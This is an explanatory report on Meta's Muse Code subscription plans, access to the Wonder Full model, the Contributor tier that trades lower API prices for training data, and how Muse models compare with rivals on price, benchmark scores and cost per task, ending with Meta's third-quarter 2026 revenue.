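The multiples show how the plans compare but not how much work any of them covers. Le Recul's table doesn't give the Everyday plan's allowance in tokens, requests or hours, so the size of an allowance 80 times as large is also unknown. The table also lists no separate allowance for Wonder Full. A Power subscriber might be able to use all 20 units on that model, or Meta might limit it to a fraction of them.

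As with Wonder in the Muse app, Meta could also deduct more from the allowance for a stronger model. If each Wonder Full token counted as three Wonder tokens, a Power subscriber who used only Wonder Full would get about 6.7 units of work from an allowance of 20 units, only a third more than a High subscriber gets from Wonder for $15. If all tokens counted equally, the Power subscriber would get four times as much work as on High. Buyers who want the $50 plan for Wonder Full need to know how heavily Meta weights its tokens.

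A programmer could estimate how many jobs Power allows by taking the $5 Everyday plan for a month, running typical jobs on standard Wonder and counting how many fit. If three fit, Power should allow about 60 of the same jobs on the same model. The test can't show how fast Wonder Full uses up the allowance, because the Everyday plan doesn't include Wonder Full.

### Two ways to buy the wrong plan

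Meta's announcement, and the press reports that repeated its wording, could lead a customer to buy a $5 or $15 Muse Code plan expecting Wonder Full, which neither plan includes. The announcement's phrase "Muse Code subscribers" appears to cover all four plans. Kanchwala (2026), for instance, wrote in *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* that Wonder Full was limited to Muse Code subscribers.

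The narrower rule comes from Meta's developer pages. According to The Rundown University, Meta's page for the model limits Wonder Full to "eligible" Power and Maximum plans, "where available". Le Recul, also working from Meta's plan documentation, lists the model on the same two plans. Le Fil IA does too, with the same prices of $50 and $200, but its article is weaker evidence because AI agents wrote it from another site's report and no human read it before publication.

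The Rundown University and Le Recul agree, which is good evidence because each consulted Meta's documentation and they published four days apart. Their account is also consistent with the announcement, since Power and Maximum customers are Muse Code subscribers. Meta's short description left out a condition that matters to buyers. The words "eligible" and "where available" may refer to other conditions, and The Rundown University warns that plan benefits can differ by region. A programmer outside the United States should check that the plan's description lists Wonder Full before paying $50 for it.

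The other likely mistake is to buy a subscription to the wrong product. The Muse app and Muse Code both have a plan called Power:

| Plan name | Muse app | Muse Code |
|---|---|---|
| Power | $20 a month | $50 a month |
| Maximum | $100 a month | $200 a month |

Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) calls the app's more expensive plan "Max", which slightly reduces the overlap in plan names, but the app and Muse Code still both have a "Power" plan. A customer who has read that "the Power plan" includes Wonder Full could easily subscribe to the app's $20 plan by mistake and get neither that model nor a Muse Code subscription. The app's $100 plan doesn't include Wonder Full either, though it costs twice as much as the $50 Muse Code plan that does.

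The Rundown University advises readers not to buy one subscription "assuming it includes every product called Muse". A person who wants an agent for errands and Wonder Full for programming would need both the app and Muse Code, which together cost at least $50 a month with the app's free tier or $70 with its Power plan.

### What the subscription pays for

A Muse Code subscription covers only requests sent with its dedicated credential, which count against the plan's allowance. According to The Rundown University, requests sent with any other API key cost extra, even on the $200-a-month plan.

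On its *Authentication* page, Meta recommends storing an ordinary key in an environment variable, a named setting that programs on the computer can read. Meta's official software kits automatically read the key from that setting when the developer doesn't supply another.

This convenience can lead to an unexpected bill. If a Power subscriber asks Muse Code to write a program that uses Wonder to sort customer emails, and then to test it on 1,000 of them, the subscription covers writing the program. But when the program runs, it sends its own requests to the Meta Model API, probably with the key stored on the computer. If each email takes 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the test costs $18 on top of the subscription.

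The rule has the same effect on programmers who prefer another company's coding agent. They can connect that agent to Wonder with an API key and pay by the token, but they can't use a Muse Code allowance or get Wonder Full this way.

Meta recommends a separate key for each application, mainly so that a customer can delete a leaked key without breaking the other applications. Separate keys should also make it easier to tell which program caused a charge. A subscriber who never intends to pay by the token can avoid keeping an ordinary key on the machine.

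### What $50 and $200 buy at Wonder's rates

Wonder's API prices give a rough idea of how much use would justify a subscription. Each figure below assumes the customer spends the whole sum on one thing. The last column uses the 50-call job from the previous section.

| Sum | Output tokens | New input tokens | Cached input tokens | 50-call jobs with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.5 million | 12.5 million | 250 million | 21 |
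| $200 | 10 million | 50 million | 1 billion | 84 |

Paying by the token for standard Wonder is cheaper than the Power plan for anyone who runs fewer than 21 such jobs a month. That is about one per working day, which a programmer who delegates much of the work to an agent will easily exceed. Without caching, each job costs $21, so $50 covers only two.

By the same comparison, Power has to cover at least 21 of these jobs to save a Wonder user money. Because Power's allowance is 20 times Everyday's, the $5 Everyday plan would have to cover slightly more than one. Meta has good reason to set the allowance above that level, since few people would pay in advance for something they could get for less by paying as they go.

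Wonder Full has no token rate and may use more or fewer tokens than Wonder on the same job, so none of this shows what it costs.

Dividing the subscription fee by the usage allowance doesn't give a per-token price either, because the allowance is unknown. If the $50 Power plan included 10 million Wonder Full output tokens a month and nothing else, a subscriber who used them all would pay $5 per million, a quarter of Wonder's output rate. If it included only one million, the price would be $50 per million, two and a half times Wonder's rate.

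Going by the published usage multiples, Meta charges nothing extra for Wonder Full and even discounts the usage sold with it. At the High plan's price of $3 a unit, 20 units would cost $60, but the Power plan provides 20 units and Wonder Full for $50. Either Wonder Full uses up the allowance faster than the other models do, or Meta treats access to it as a reward for spending $50. That access is expensive for a light user, who has to buy 20 times the Everyday allowance even to use Wonder Full on one hard bug a month.

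### Why Meta might keep Wonder Full in Muse Code

Meta gave no reason for the restriction in its newsroom announcement, so all possible explanations are inferences from how it sells its models.

A shortage of computing capacity would explain much of this. An API customer may be a company that sends requests on behalf of thousands of its own users. At the limit reported for Spark, 4 million tokens a minute, a single team could in theory send 5.8 billion tokens a day. A Muse Code subscriber is usually one programmer with a fixed allowance, so demand from subscribers is much easier to forecast. Excluding the $5 and $15 plans reduces that demand further.

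But Meta could have protected its capacity on the API too, with a high price or a low rate limit. The published multiples don't look much like a sign of scarcity either, because the price per unit of usage is lowest on the two plans that include Wonder Full. A shortage explains the allowance better than it explains Wonder Full's absence from the API.

Meta may also want more control over how people use the model. In Muse Code, Meta writes the instructions added to each request and chooses the model's tools. It can change or withdraw Wonder Full by updating one program. Other companies soon build API models into their products, and they complain when those models change. An allowance also slows rivals trying to collect large numbers of the model's answers to train on.

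This control has limits. The Rundown University tested standard Wonder in Muse Code's headless mode, which lets a script run the agent without the interactive screen. If Wonder Full works in that mode too, a subscriber can automate it almost as freely as an API customer, up to the plan's allowance. People can also ask a coding tool about chemistry, so the restriction alone does little to reduce the biological and chemical risks that Meta assessed in the model card.

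A related possibility is that Wonder Full works best in Meta's own tool. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that it "co-trained" Spark 1.2 with Muse Code so that the model would perform best there. Meta may have done the same with Wonder Full, which would give it some reason to keep customers from judging the model in less suitable software. But Meta sold Spark 1.2 through the API despite the joint training, so this can't be a sufficient reason.

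Muse Code entered a market where programmers already had Codex and Claude Code, and PYMNTS's *Meta Releases Coding Agent in Beta Amid Pressure to Monetize AI* (2026) linked its release to the pressure on Meta to earn money from AI. Wonder Full isn't available anywhere else, which gives people a reason to install the tool and to choose a $50 plan over a $5 one. Subscribers also let Meta train on their work by default, which may be worth more to the company than some of the fees.

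Meta probably did need to attract programmers. By mid-November, Amplifying's *muse code*, a tracker of coding agents, had attributed 568 public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) to Muse Code. Amplifying counts only commits on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that explicitly credit the tool. The true number is certainly higher, because the count leaves out private projects and commits that name only a Muse model. Still, 568 is a small public total for a tool that had been available for three months.

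Meta does let programmers download a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters according to Meta's *News for Developers*. When they run it on their own systems, Meta can't charge for that use or cap it. Meta is evidently willing to give up control of a large model, which makes it more likely that it kept Wonder Full back because that model is its strongest and the most useful for selling subscriptions.

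It is hard to tell from outside whether Meta restricted Wonder Full because it was short of computing capacity or because it wanted to attract programmers to Muse Code, and both may have played a part. If Meta puts the model on the API once it has more capacity, the shortage was probably the main reason. If it adds the model to the $5 and $15 plans but still keeps it off the API, it more likely wanted to draw programmers to Muse Code.

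## The Contributor tier: lower prices in exchange for training data

Muse Code subscribers let Meta train on their work unless they change a setting. This arrangement began with the Contributor tier, which Meta introduced on 5 August 2026 alongside Muse Code and Spark 1.2. Customers on this tier pay a small fraction of Spark's standard price, and in return Meta may train future models on their prompts and Spark's responses.

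According to Vercel, the Contributor tier runs the same model as the other tier, with the same capabilities. Meta kept the offer for Spark 1.3 at the same prices.

| | Contributor | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $0.10 | $1.25 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.002 | $0.15 |
| Output, per million tokens | $0.20 | $4.25 |
| Requests a minute | 100 | 3,000 |
| Tokens a minute | 3 million | 4 million |
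| Meta may train on the content | Yes | No |
| Meta covers some copyright claims | No | Yes |

The rates come from Meta's price table for Spark 1.3. The limits come from eesel AI, which listed them in August for Spark 1.2. LiteLLM gave the same request limits for Spark 1.3 in September.

On Contributor, input is 12.5 times cheaper, output about 21 times cheaper, and cached input 75 times cheaper. Agents benefit most from the lower cached rate. The 50-call job that costs about $1.07 on standard Spark with caching would cost about 3 cents on Contributor.

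Meta's *Models* documentation describes the tier as a way for developers to prototype, test integrations and scale up experiments without the usual cost. LiteLLM found no end date for the discount.

The discount seems to have applied only to Spark. On 6 October Adi found it only on Spark 1.3 and 1.2, and OpenRouter's mid-October list had Contributor versions of Spark but none of Wonder. It is unclear whether Meta has added one since. With the same proportional discounts, Wonder would cost $0.32 for input and $0.94 for output, less than standard Spark. Meta may not be willing to discount Wonder that much in exchange for the data.

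### What Meta may do with the data

Meta rewrote its API terms for the new tier. The new version dates from 5 August, according to *Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' legal documents. Its sentence-by-sentence comparison shows that Meta had previously promised not to train on content from any paying customer. Since August, the promise has covered only use at the standard price.

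On the Contributor tier, Meta may use prompts and responses to improve its "products and services" as well as its AI models, though its developer documentation mentions only the training of future models. Meta counts as prompts both what a person types and any code, libraries, databases or other material the customer lets the service read through a connection to another program.

A coding session also contains the agent's plans, its failed attempts and the corrections engineers make, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the software vendor Sedai. The corrections are probably especially valuable to Meta because they show both a mistake and how a skilled person fixed it.

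Before training on this material, Meta takes steps to separate it from the customer's account and API key, but a file can still contain a name or a password. Meta may also skip those steps when it uses the material for evaluation or for safety and quality reviews. Contributor customers acknowledge that a model trained on their content may produce something similar or identical for somebody else.

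Meta promises not to train its models on Standard customers' content. It may still keep that content for as long as it needs to run the service or investigate abuse, have people review it, and use it to improve its safety and security systems. Customers who want Meta to keep nothing have to ask its sales team, according to eesel AI.

Meta also promises Standard customers that it will pay the resulting damages, with some exceptions, if a third party claims that the model's unmodified output infringes its copyright. Contributor customers get no such promise, and defending a single claim could cost a company far more than it saved on tokens.

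Developers can also end up on the Contributor terms by using free credit. Unless Meta states otherwise, it treats any use paid for with promotional credit as discounted use, which it may train on. A developer who tests Wonder with free credit could therefore be giving Meta training data, even though Wonder has no Contributor price.

eesel AI quotes a developer who complained that Meta's notice about this was missing when it handed out $20 credits in July. However, the terms of 8 July already put promotional credit in the category Meta could train on. Meta seems to have added the notice later, but not the rule.

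### Limits and countries

At launch, MacRumors reported a Contributor limit of 60 requests and 2.1 million tokens a minute. Meta had raised this to 100 requests and 3 million tokens by 17 August. eesel AI argues that a coding agent, which makes many small calls, will reach the request limit long before the token limit.

That is true only if calls average less than 30,000 tokens. The agent in the 50-call job uses 101,000 tokens a call, so if cached tokens count toward the token limit, it would reach that limit first, at 29 calls a minute compared with 39 on the standard tier. Contributor is therefore at most about a quarter slower for long tasks.

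There was also a cap on tokens over a rolling five-hour window as of 6 August, according to Verdent's *What Is Muse Code* (2026), which gives no figure for it. The window always covers the previous five hours, so a customer who reaches the cap regains capacity gradually instead of all at once. Someone using 3 million tokens a minute without a break would use 900 million in five hours, so the cap matters only if Meta set it below that.

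Verdent says the tier is available in "select countries only". Meta lists the countries in a separate policy, and the restriction also applies to the users of a customer's product. An American company with users in an excluded country must send their requests through the standard tier. Meta doesn't check where those users are or sort the requests, so the company has to do both.

### The default in Muse Code

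On the API, a developer chooses Contributor by requesting a model whose name ends in "contributor". Muse Code's default tier was less clear at first. eesel AI noticed that Meta's launch post gave Contributor as the tool's starting tier, while its configuration page listed standard Spark 1.2 as the default. Verdent cited early user reports that matched the launch post. eesel AI advised running the tool's /models command in the first session to check.

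Amplifying checked Meta's subscription plans on 12 October and found that they default to Contributor mode, which subscribers can turn off. Le Recul reported the same default four days later and noted that it applies even to people paying up to $200 a month for Meta's strongest model.

Amplifying doesn't explain where to find the setting, but it specifies that turning the mode off keeps future content out of training. Meta may still train on anything from earlier sessions, so subscribers who want to keep a private project out of training need to turn the mode off before opening it.

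Both accounts tie Contributor mode to the subscription rather than to a particular model, so it probably covers Wonder and Wonder Full as well as Spark. If so, a programmer who uses Wonder through a subscription lets Meta train on their work by default, while one who pays for Wonder by the token does not.

There may be no penalty for turning the mode off. Amplifying lists one allowance for each plan, starting at 10 to 50 prompts every five hours on the $5 plan, with no smaller allowance for people who opt out. If there is no penalty, subscribers have no financial reason to leave the mode on. But the lack of a separate allowance in the table is weak evidence, and Meta could still deduct more from the allowance for each prompt once a subscriber opts out.

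### An employer's private code

Suppose a programmer uses Spark through the API to work on an employer's private code, and the job takes 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens.

| | Standard | Contributor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | $16.75 | $1.20 | $15.55 |
| 90% of input cached | $6.85 | $0.32 | $6.53 |

A programmer who did this much every day would save about $327 over a month of 21 working days without caching, or $137 with it. That is a significant amount for a student or a small start-up, but very little compared with a professional programmer's salary.

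A programmer usually can't accept the offer alone. Anyone who uses the API for a company confirms to Meta that they have the authority to commit the company to the terms and hold the rights needed for Meta to use the material. Code written at work normally belongs to the employer, so someone with that authority has to agree. If the code belongs to a client, the employer also needs the client's permission.

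Meta's August terms prohibit customers from sending the Contributor tier any code that they intend to keep confidential or have a contractual duty to protect. Even a willing employer may therefore be unable to agree, because it would first have to stop treating the code as secret. This rules out most private code, whatever the saving. The tier is better suited to open-source projects, coursework and prototypes that nobody minds sharing.

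A company could use Contributor for its open-source work and the standard tier for everything else, but it would have to separate the two carefully, because Meta offers no way to exclude individual Contributor requests from training. An agent on the Contributor tier might open a file of customer records while looking for a bug, and the programmer might not notice.

Muse Code subscriptions are harder for an employer to control because a programmer can buy the $15 plan personally and use it at work without the company receiving a bill. Meta put these subscriptions under separate terms in September, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Content to provide Services*. It is therefore unclear whether the ban on confidential code applies to them in the same form. Either way, a subscription doesn't give the programmer the right to share the employer's code.

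Companies may also be able to use Meta's models through an authorised outside cloud platform. In terms added on 2 October, Meta commits not to receive these customers' prompts and responses or train on them.

### The argument over paying with data

Many people dislike the trade because Meta is offering it. The top-rated comments under MacRumors' launch article were almost all hostile. One reader couldn't imagine anyone giving Meta code that contained valuable intellectual property.

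Some developers were more favourable. eesel AI quotes one who liked the pricing because it was "very transparent", and another who believed Meta's promise about the standard tier partly because the company has so much experience exploiting people's private data. Others thought the discount undervalued their data, or pointed out that hosts that keep no data offer models from the Chinese company DeepSeek at similar prices.

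In *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs*, Tunguz described the tier as the advertising model coming to AI and wrote that no other model provider offered such an explicit trade on its API. Tunguz treats the price gap of $1.15 per million input tokens and $4.05 per million output tokens as a surcharge for privacy. The gap probably overstates the price of privacy, since the standard price also buys higher limits and the cover for copyright claims. Meta may also be pricing Contributor low to win programmers from its rivals, whatever the data is worth.

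Another objection is about who chooses the cheap tier. Kilo's *Meta Will Cut Your Token Bill 20x* predicts that it will be whoever has been told to keep the AI bill down. Kilo has an interest in this argument because it sells access to many companies' models, including Spark at the standard rate, but the problem is real. If a company that checks leases chose Contributor, the company would get the discount and the tenants who uploaded the leases would supply the data. Meta's terms prohibit sending personal information to the tier, which should rule this out, but Meta relies on the company to comply.

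Meta doesn't seem to have answered these critics directly, but it presents the arrangement as the customer's choice. Sedai quotes "Opt in to help improve the model" from Meta's pricing page, and the API terms make customers responsible for selecting the right tier.

For the API, that is a fair description. The two versions have different names and prices, and a line under each explains how Meta uses the data. Many customers have evidently made the choice knowingly. OpenRouter had processed about 27 times as many tokens with the discounted Spark 1.3 as with the standard version, though a few heavy users could account for much of that, and a low price encourages heavy use.

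The description fits Muse Code subscriptions much less well, because subscribers are enrolled by default. API customers can also see exactly how large a discount they get for their data, whereas subscribers see only a single monthly fee. Someone paying $200 a month could reasonably assume that Meta wouldn't also train on their data, especially since Meta promised this to paying customers in its API terms until August.

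GitHub uses a similar default. Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it may train on what users type into its AI features and what they get back, including code from private projects, unless they opt out. Programmers may therefore half expect such a setting, but they can't refuse it unless they know about it. Meta could give new subscribers a real choice by asking them before their first session and showing what, if anything, they would get for agreeing.

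## How the prices compare with rival models and subscriptions

Muse Wonder and its nearest rival are tied on token prices alone, but the comparison looks much less even after accounting for how many tokens each model uses and how well it does the job.

### Token prices

Meta appears to have copied Muse Wonder's price from Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Kanchwala reported in October that both cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Anthropic's own figures confirm the $4 input price for Opus 5.5, because it charges $0.20 per million cached tokens and describes this as 5% of the standard input price. Wonder has the same cached rate. The $20 output price for Opus 5.5 comes from Kanchwala's report, but it fits Anthropic's usual practice of charging five times as much for output as for input.

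The last column below shows what the 50-call job from the API section would cost with caching, assuming every model uses the same number of tokens.

| Model | Input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | 50-call job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $1.68 |
| Muse Wonder | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $2.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $2.38 |
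| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $3.78 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $8.40 |

The prices for Fable, Anthropic's more expensive line, come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the prices for Astra and Sol come from OpenAI. Both OpenAI models date from September, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra may be priced differently.

Fable's headline prices are double Wonder's, but the job costs only 1.6 times as much on Fable because the two have the same cached rate. Astra is expensive for agents because its cached rate is five times Wonder's. Cached text accounts for $4.90 of the $8.40 that the job costs on Astra.

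OpenAI also charges 25% more than the input price to put text into the cache, which would raise Astra's bill to $8.65. Anthropic charges separately for this too, but Wonder's listing has no such charge, so Wonder may be slightly cheaper than Opus in practice. The gap with Astra widens on very long prompts, where OpenAI doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by 50%.

Wonder's rivals have been getting cheaper. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September at half the price of the model it replaced, according to Yotta Labs (2026), and Anthropic cut Fable from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 with version 5.2. Wonder's price seems to have stayed the same through its first month.

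### One subscription or two

Anthropic's Max plan costs $100 a month and covers conversations with Claude, longer background jobs such as reports and spreadsheets, and the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* Meta, by contrast, charges separately for the Muse app and Muse Code.

| Ways to get an assistant and a coding agent | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Muse app's free tier and Muse Code's Power plan | $50 |
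| Power plans for both Meta products | $70 |
| Claude Max | $100 |
| Maximum plans for both Meta products | $300 |

Two subscriptions together can therefore cost less than a single one, and the $50 and $70 combinations both include Wonder Full. The amount of work they cover is much harder to compare than their prices. Anthropic defines Max as five times the usage of its cheaper Pro plan, and Meta also uses multiples, neither of which converts easily into tokens.

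The single subscription is more flexible. A Max customer who does little programming one week can presumably use more of the allowance for other work, while an unused Muse Code allowance can't be used in the Muse app. Max also includes monthly credits for Anthropic's API, so a subscriber can test a program that calls Claude without paying extra at first. Meta's separate plans suit people who want only one product, especially programmers satisfied with standard Wonder for $5 or $15.

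The companies also differ in who gets the strongest model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on all its paid plans for individuals, with a separate weekly limit on Max. OpenAI doesn't charge extra for GPT-6 Astra inside ChatGPT, according to Yotta Labs. Meta launched Wonder Full only in a coding tool, so someone who wanted it for an insurance claim had to work in a terminal. Meta could also contain the cost with a weekly limit like Anthropic's, letting more subscribers use Wonder Full but only a little each.

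### Why Wonder's score fell from 52 to 44

Artificial Analysis combines the results of several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. In October, Kanchwala reported scores of 56 for Wonder Full and 52 for Wonder. Opus 5.5 scored 58, and GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the older Fable 5.1 each scored 53. By 9 November, Artificial Analysis listed Wonder's score as 44.

On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of the index with version 5, which dropped three benchmarks, added two and upgraded three more. The model itself hadn't become worse, and other models' scores changed as well. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on the old version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5*, and scores 37 on the new one.

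An October score therefore can't be compared with a November one, and the difference between Wonder Full's 56 and Wonder's 44 doesn't measure how much better Wonder Full is. Both models have scores on the old version, where the gap was four points.

Scores can be compared fairly within each version, and Wonder trails its rivals by much more on version 5 than on version 4.3. The gap grew from one point to 13 against GPT-6 Astra, which scores 57 on version 5, and from six points to 14 against Opus 5.5.

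One possible reason is that 60% of the new index relies on private questions or answers, which are less likely to have been in models' training data. Another is that the new version gives much more weight to two difficult benchmarks, one of scientific research tasks and one of changes to real software projects, and Wonder may be weaker at those. The overall scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but either one should worry a buyer who chose Wonder because of its October results.

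### What a finished task costs

Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a job because models use different numbers of tokens. If a task needs *N* new input tokens, *C* cached tokens and *W* output tokens, and the corresponding prices are *p*, *q* and *r*, the task costs

*pN* + *qC* + *rW*.

A price list gives only *p*, *q* and *r*. The other three variables depend on how long the model reasons, how many steps it takes and how often it has to start again.

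Artificial Analysis measures cost per task directly. When it introduced the measure in June, it divided the total cost of running a model through the index by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It now publishes a weighted average. It uses the token counts that each company's API reports and live measurements of cache hit rates.

All the figures below are from version 5, with each model at its maximum reasoning effort.

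| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | $2.39 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |

The first three rows date from the launch of version 5. The figures for Wonder, Spark and Ember are from early December, when Artificial Analysis was using a slightly revised version, 5.0.2. Haiku's figures are from November. Small differences between rows from different dates mean little, but most of the differences here are large.

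Wonder and Opus have the same list prices, but a task costs 44% more on Opus. Astra charges two and a half times Wonder's rates for input and output tokens and five times its rate for cached tokens. At those prices, the tokens Wonder used would have cost at least $17.38. Astra's tasks cost $6.24, so it must have used far fewer tokens, and it still scored 13 points higher than Wonder.

GPT-6.1 Sol is a bigger problem for Meta because it scores 11 points higher than Wonder at less than a fifth of the cost. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scores higher than Wonder, at 50. Artificial Analysis put the cost per task of the ten leading models, including Argon, between $0.96 and $13.04.

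Newer models have since taken the top places. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranks Fable 5.2 first in early December, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra.

A Wonder task costs $4.56 at high reasoning effort, about a third less than at maximum, and the score falls from 44 to 41. Opus's settings span a wider range, with the lowest costing $0.98 a task and scoring 35.

### Muse Ember

Wonder is expensive next to Muse Ember, Meta's cheapest model, which went on sale on 9 November at $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.004 for cached input and $0.50 for output. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Ember for tasks that agents repeat all day, such as calling tools, sorting requests, extracting information and reading long documents.

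Ember costs an average of $0.14 a task, about a fiftieth of what Wonder costs. Most of that difference comes from list prices. Ember's input and output prices are a fortieth of Wonder's, and its cached input price is a fiftieth. Ember is also faster, taking 4.2 minutes a task compared with Wonder's 18.

Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same score and the same input and output prices as Ember, so comparing the two shows the effect of token use more clearly. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Haiku costs almost three times as much per task. It uses roughly three times as many output tokens, and its cached input is more expensive.

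Ember scores one point lower than Spark 1.3 and costs about a seventeenth as much. That also weakens the case for the Contributor tier, which charges the same $0.10 for Spark's input.

Ember's main weakness is knowledge. It answered only 21.1% of the questions correctly on a factual benchmark, against 34.7% for Haiku, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. As a result, it also gives false answers half as often as Haiku. The gaps may not matter much for an agent that can search the web or read a customer's files, but they would for a chatbot that answers from memory.

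Meta replaced Ember with Ember 1.1 within a month. On 8 December, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the new version cost 30% less for input and output and averaged $0.08 a task. Wonder on high effort also scores 41 but costs 57 times as much. However, Ember 1.1 is less cautious than the first version and gives false answers more often.

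### Where Wonder Full leads and trails

Wonder Full has no token price, so it has no comparable cost per task. The standard model's score also understates Wonder Full's performance.

Wonder Full's clearest lead is on SWE-Marathon, which Meta uses to test whether a model can keep working on a long software project. In Meta's own results, reported by Kanchwala, Wonder Full scored 57.5, compared with 46.3 for Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Both rivals beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a terminal, and Opus also beat it on health questions. This pattern fits Meta's decision to train the model on long tasks. A programmer with many short jobs may therefore see little of the advantage.

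Wonder Full has one notable lead in independent tests. On GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis found that the model met every requirement in 33% of attempts, more than any other model. Leases and insurance claims are documents of this kind, so the result supports Meta's advertising better than the coding scores do. However, Wonder Full still missed at least one requirement in about two-thirds of attempts, so a customer shouldn't rely on its reading of a contract without checking it.

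Coding scores often measure a model together with the agent software that runs it. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Ember 46 on its Coding Agent Index, Haiku 5.5 37 and OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna 31. But Ember ran in Muse Code, Haiku in Claude Code and Luna in OpenAI's Codex. The scores can help someone choose between those three combinations, but they don't show whether Ember would still lead if all three models ran in the same tool.

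A comparison within Muse Code avoids this problem, and Wonder does badly in it. In the December results from Artificial Analysis, Ember 1.1 scored 46 at $0.08 a task, while Wonder scored 44 at $7.59. These scores come from version 2.1 of the coding index, on which the first Ember scored 40, so they shouldn't be compared with the November figures either.

### Which jobs still justify Wonder

Wonder is hard to justify for routine work. It and Ember both scored about 68% on AutomationBench-AA, which tests models on office workflows across several business programs. A company that wants to file invoices or update customer records would pay around 50 times as much for Wonder as for Ember, with no sign of a better result.

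Wonder can still be worth the money when mistakes are expensive. It costs nearly $7 more per task than Ember, or about $700 more per 100 tasks. If we assume it would complete ten more of those tasks correctly, each avoided failure would have to save at least about $70 to cover the difference. That is plausible for an insurance claim but very unlikely for sorting email. Buyers would need to measure the actual number of avoided failures on their own work, because a gap in index points isn't a gap in success rates.

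When a program can check the result, as is often the case for software with good tests, a developer could run Ember first and send only the failures to Wonder. If Ember succeeded half the time, the average cost would be about $3.62 a task instead of $6.95. This doesn't work for a lease summary, because someone has to read the lease to know whether the summary is wrong.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than Wonder for much less money, so a new API customer with no other reason to choose Meta should probably try Sol first, even for difficult jobs. Wonder could still do better on a particular kind of document or task, but the customer would have to test both to find out.

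Wonder is much better value on Muse Code's cheapest plan. At API prices, a single task from the coding benchmark costs more than the plan's $5 monthly fee, so a subscriber who finishes even one task of that size in a month is likely to save money. Amplifying lists the plan's allowance as 10 to 50 prompts every five hours.

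## What the tiers contribute to Meta's revenue beyond advertising

Almost all of Meta's revenue still comes from advertising, and the company would need a very large number of customers at these prices to change that. Its latest quarterly results cover the period to 30 September 2026, twelve days before it released Wonder.

### Revenue and spending in the third quarter

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the quarter, 26% more than a year earlier. The advertising figure below comes from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The other two figures come from 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of Meta's call with analysts on 21 October.

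| Source of revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $63.06 billion | 97.6% |
| Other revenue from Meta's apps | $1.1 billion | 1.7% |
| Reality Labs (headsets and smart glasses) | $0.44 billion | 0.7% |

Meta's revenue lines do not list AI subscriptions or API sales separately, though both presumably fall under other revenue. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, attributed the growth in other revenue mainly to subscriptions and to the messages businesses pay to send on WhatsApp.

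That line grew 59% in a year, but this isn't clear evidence that the Muse products contributed. It had also grown 59% the year before, to $690 million, according to PPC Land (2025), and Meta wasn't selling any Muse products then. The products also had little time to affect revenue in 2026. By the end of September, Muse Code's subscriptions had been on sale for a month and the Muse app's for 23 days.

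Meta's spending on AI is far larger than its non-advertising revenue. It spent $34.91 billion on servers, data centres and other capital projects during the quarter, and expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion over the year. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was negative $2.12 billion, down from $10.63 billion a year earlier.

At the end of September, Meta also had about $810 billion in spending commitments under leases that hadn't begun and contracts it couldn't cancel, as 李 reports in *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路*.

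Operating profit fell 37% because of a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. Without that charge it would have risen by 11%, so the fall is a poor measure of what AI costs.

### What Meta told investors

Investors had been asking for months what they would get for this spending. In June, *Meta Facing Pressure to Show It Can Monetize AI Creations* (PYMNTS, 2026) described substantial pressure on the company as its shares lagged. In October, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cited Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who wrote in a note before the results that investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would turn into returns.

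On the October call, Zuckerberg outlined for analysts how Muse should earn money. Most people will use it for free, and businesses will pay a fee when it helps them complete a sale. Subscriptions are for people who want more tokens or more advanced models, and for businesses that want extra features.

Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked whether Meta would build a large audience before trying to earn money from it, as it has usually done. Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI* that Zuckerberg said Meta would start trying to earn money "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook", because of computing costs and how much people were already shopping through the agent.

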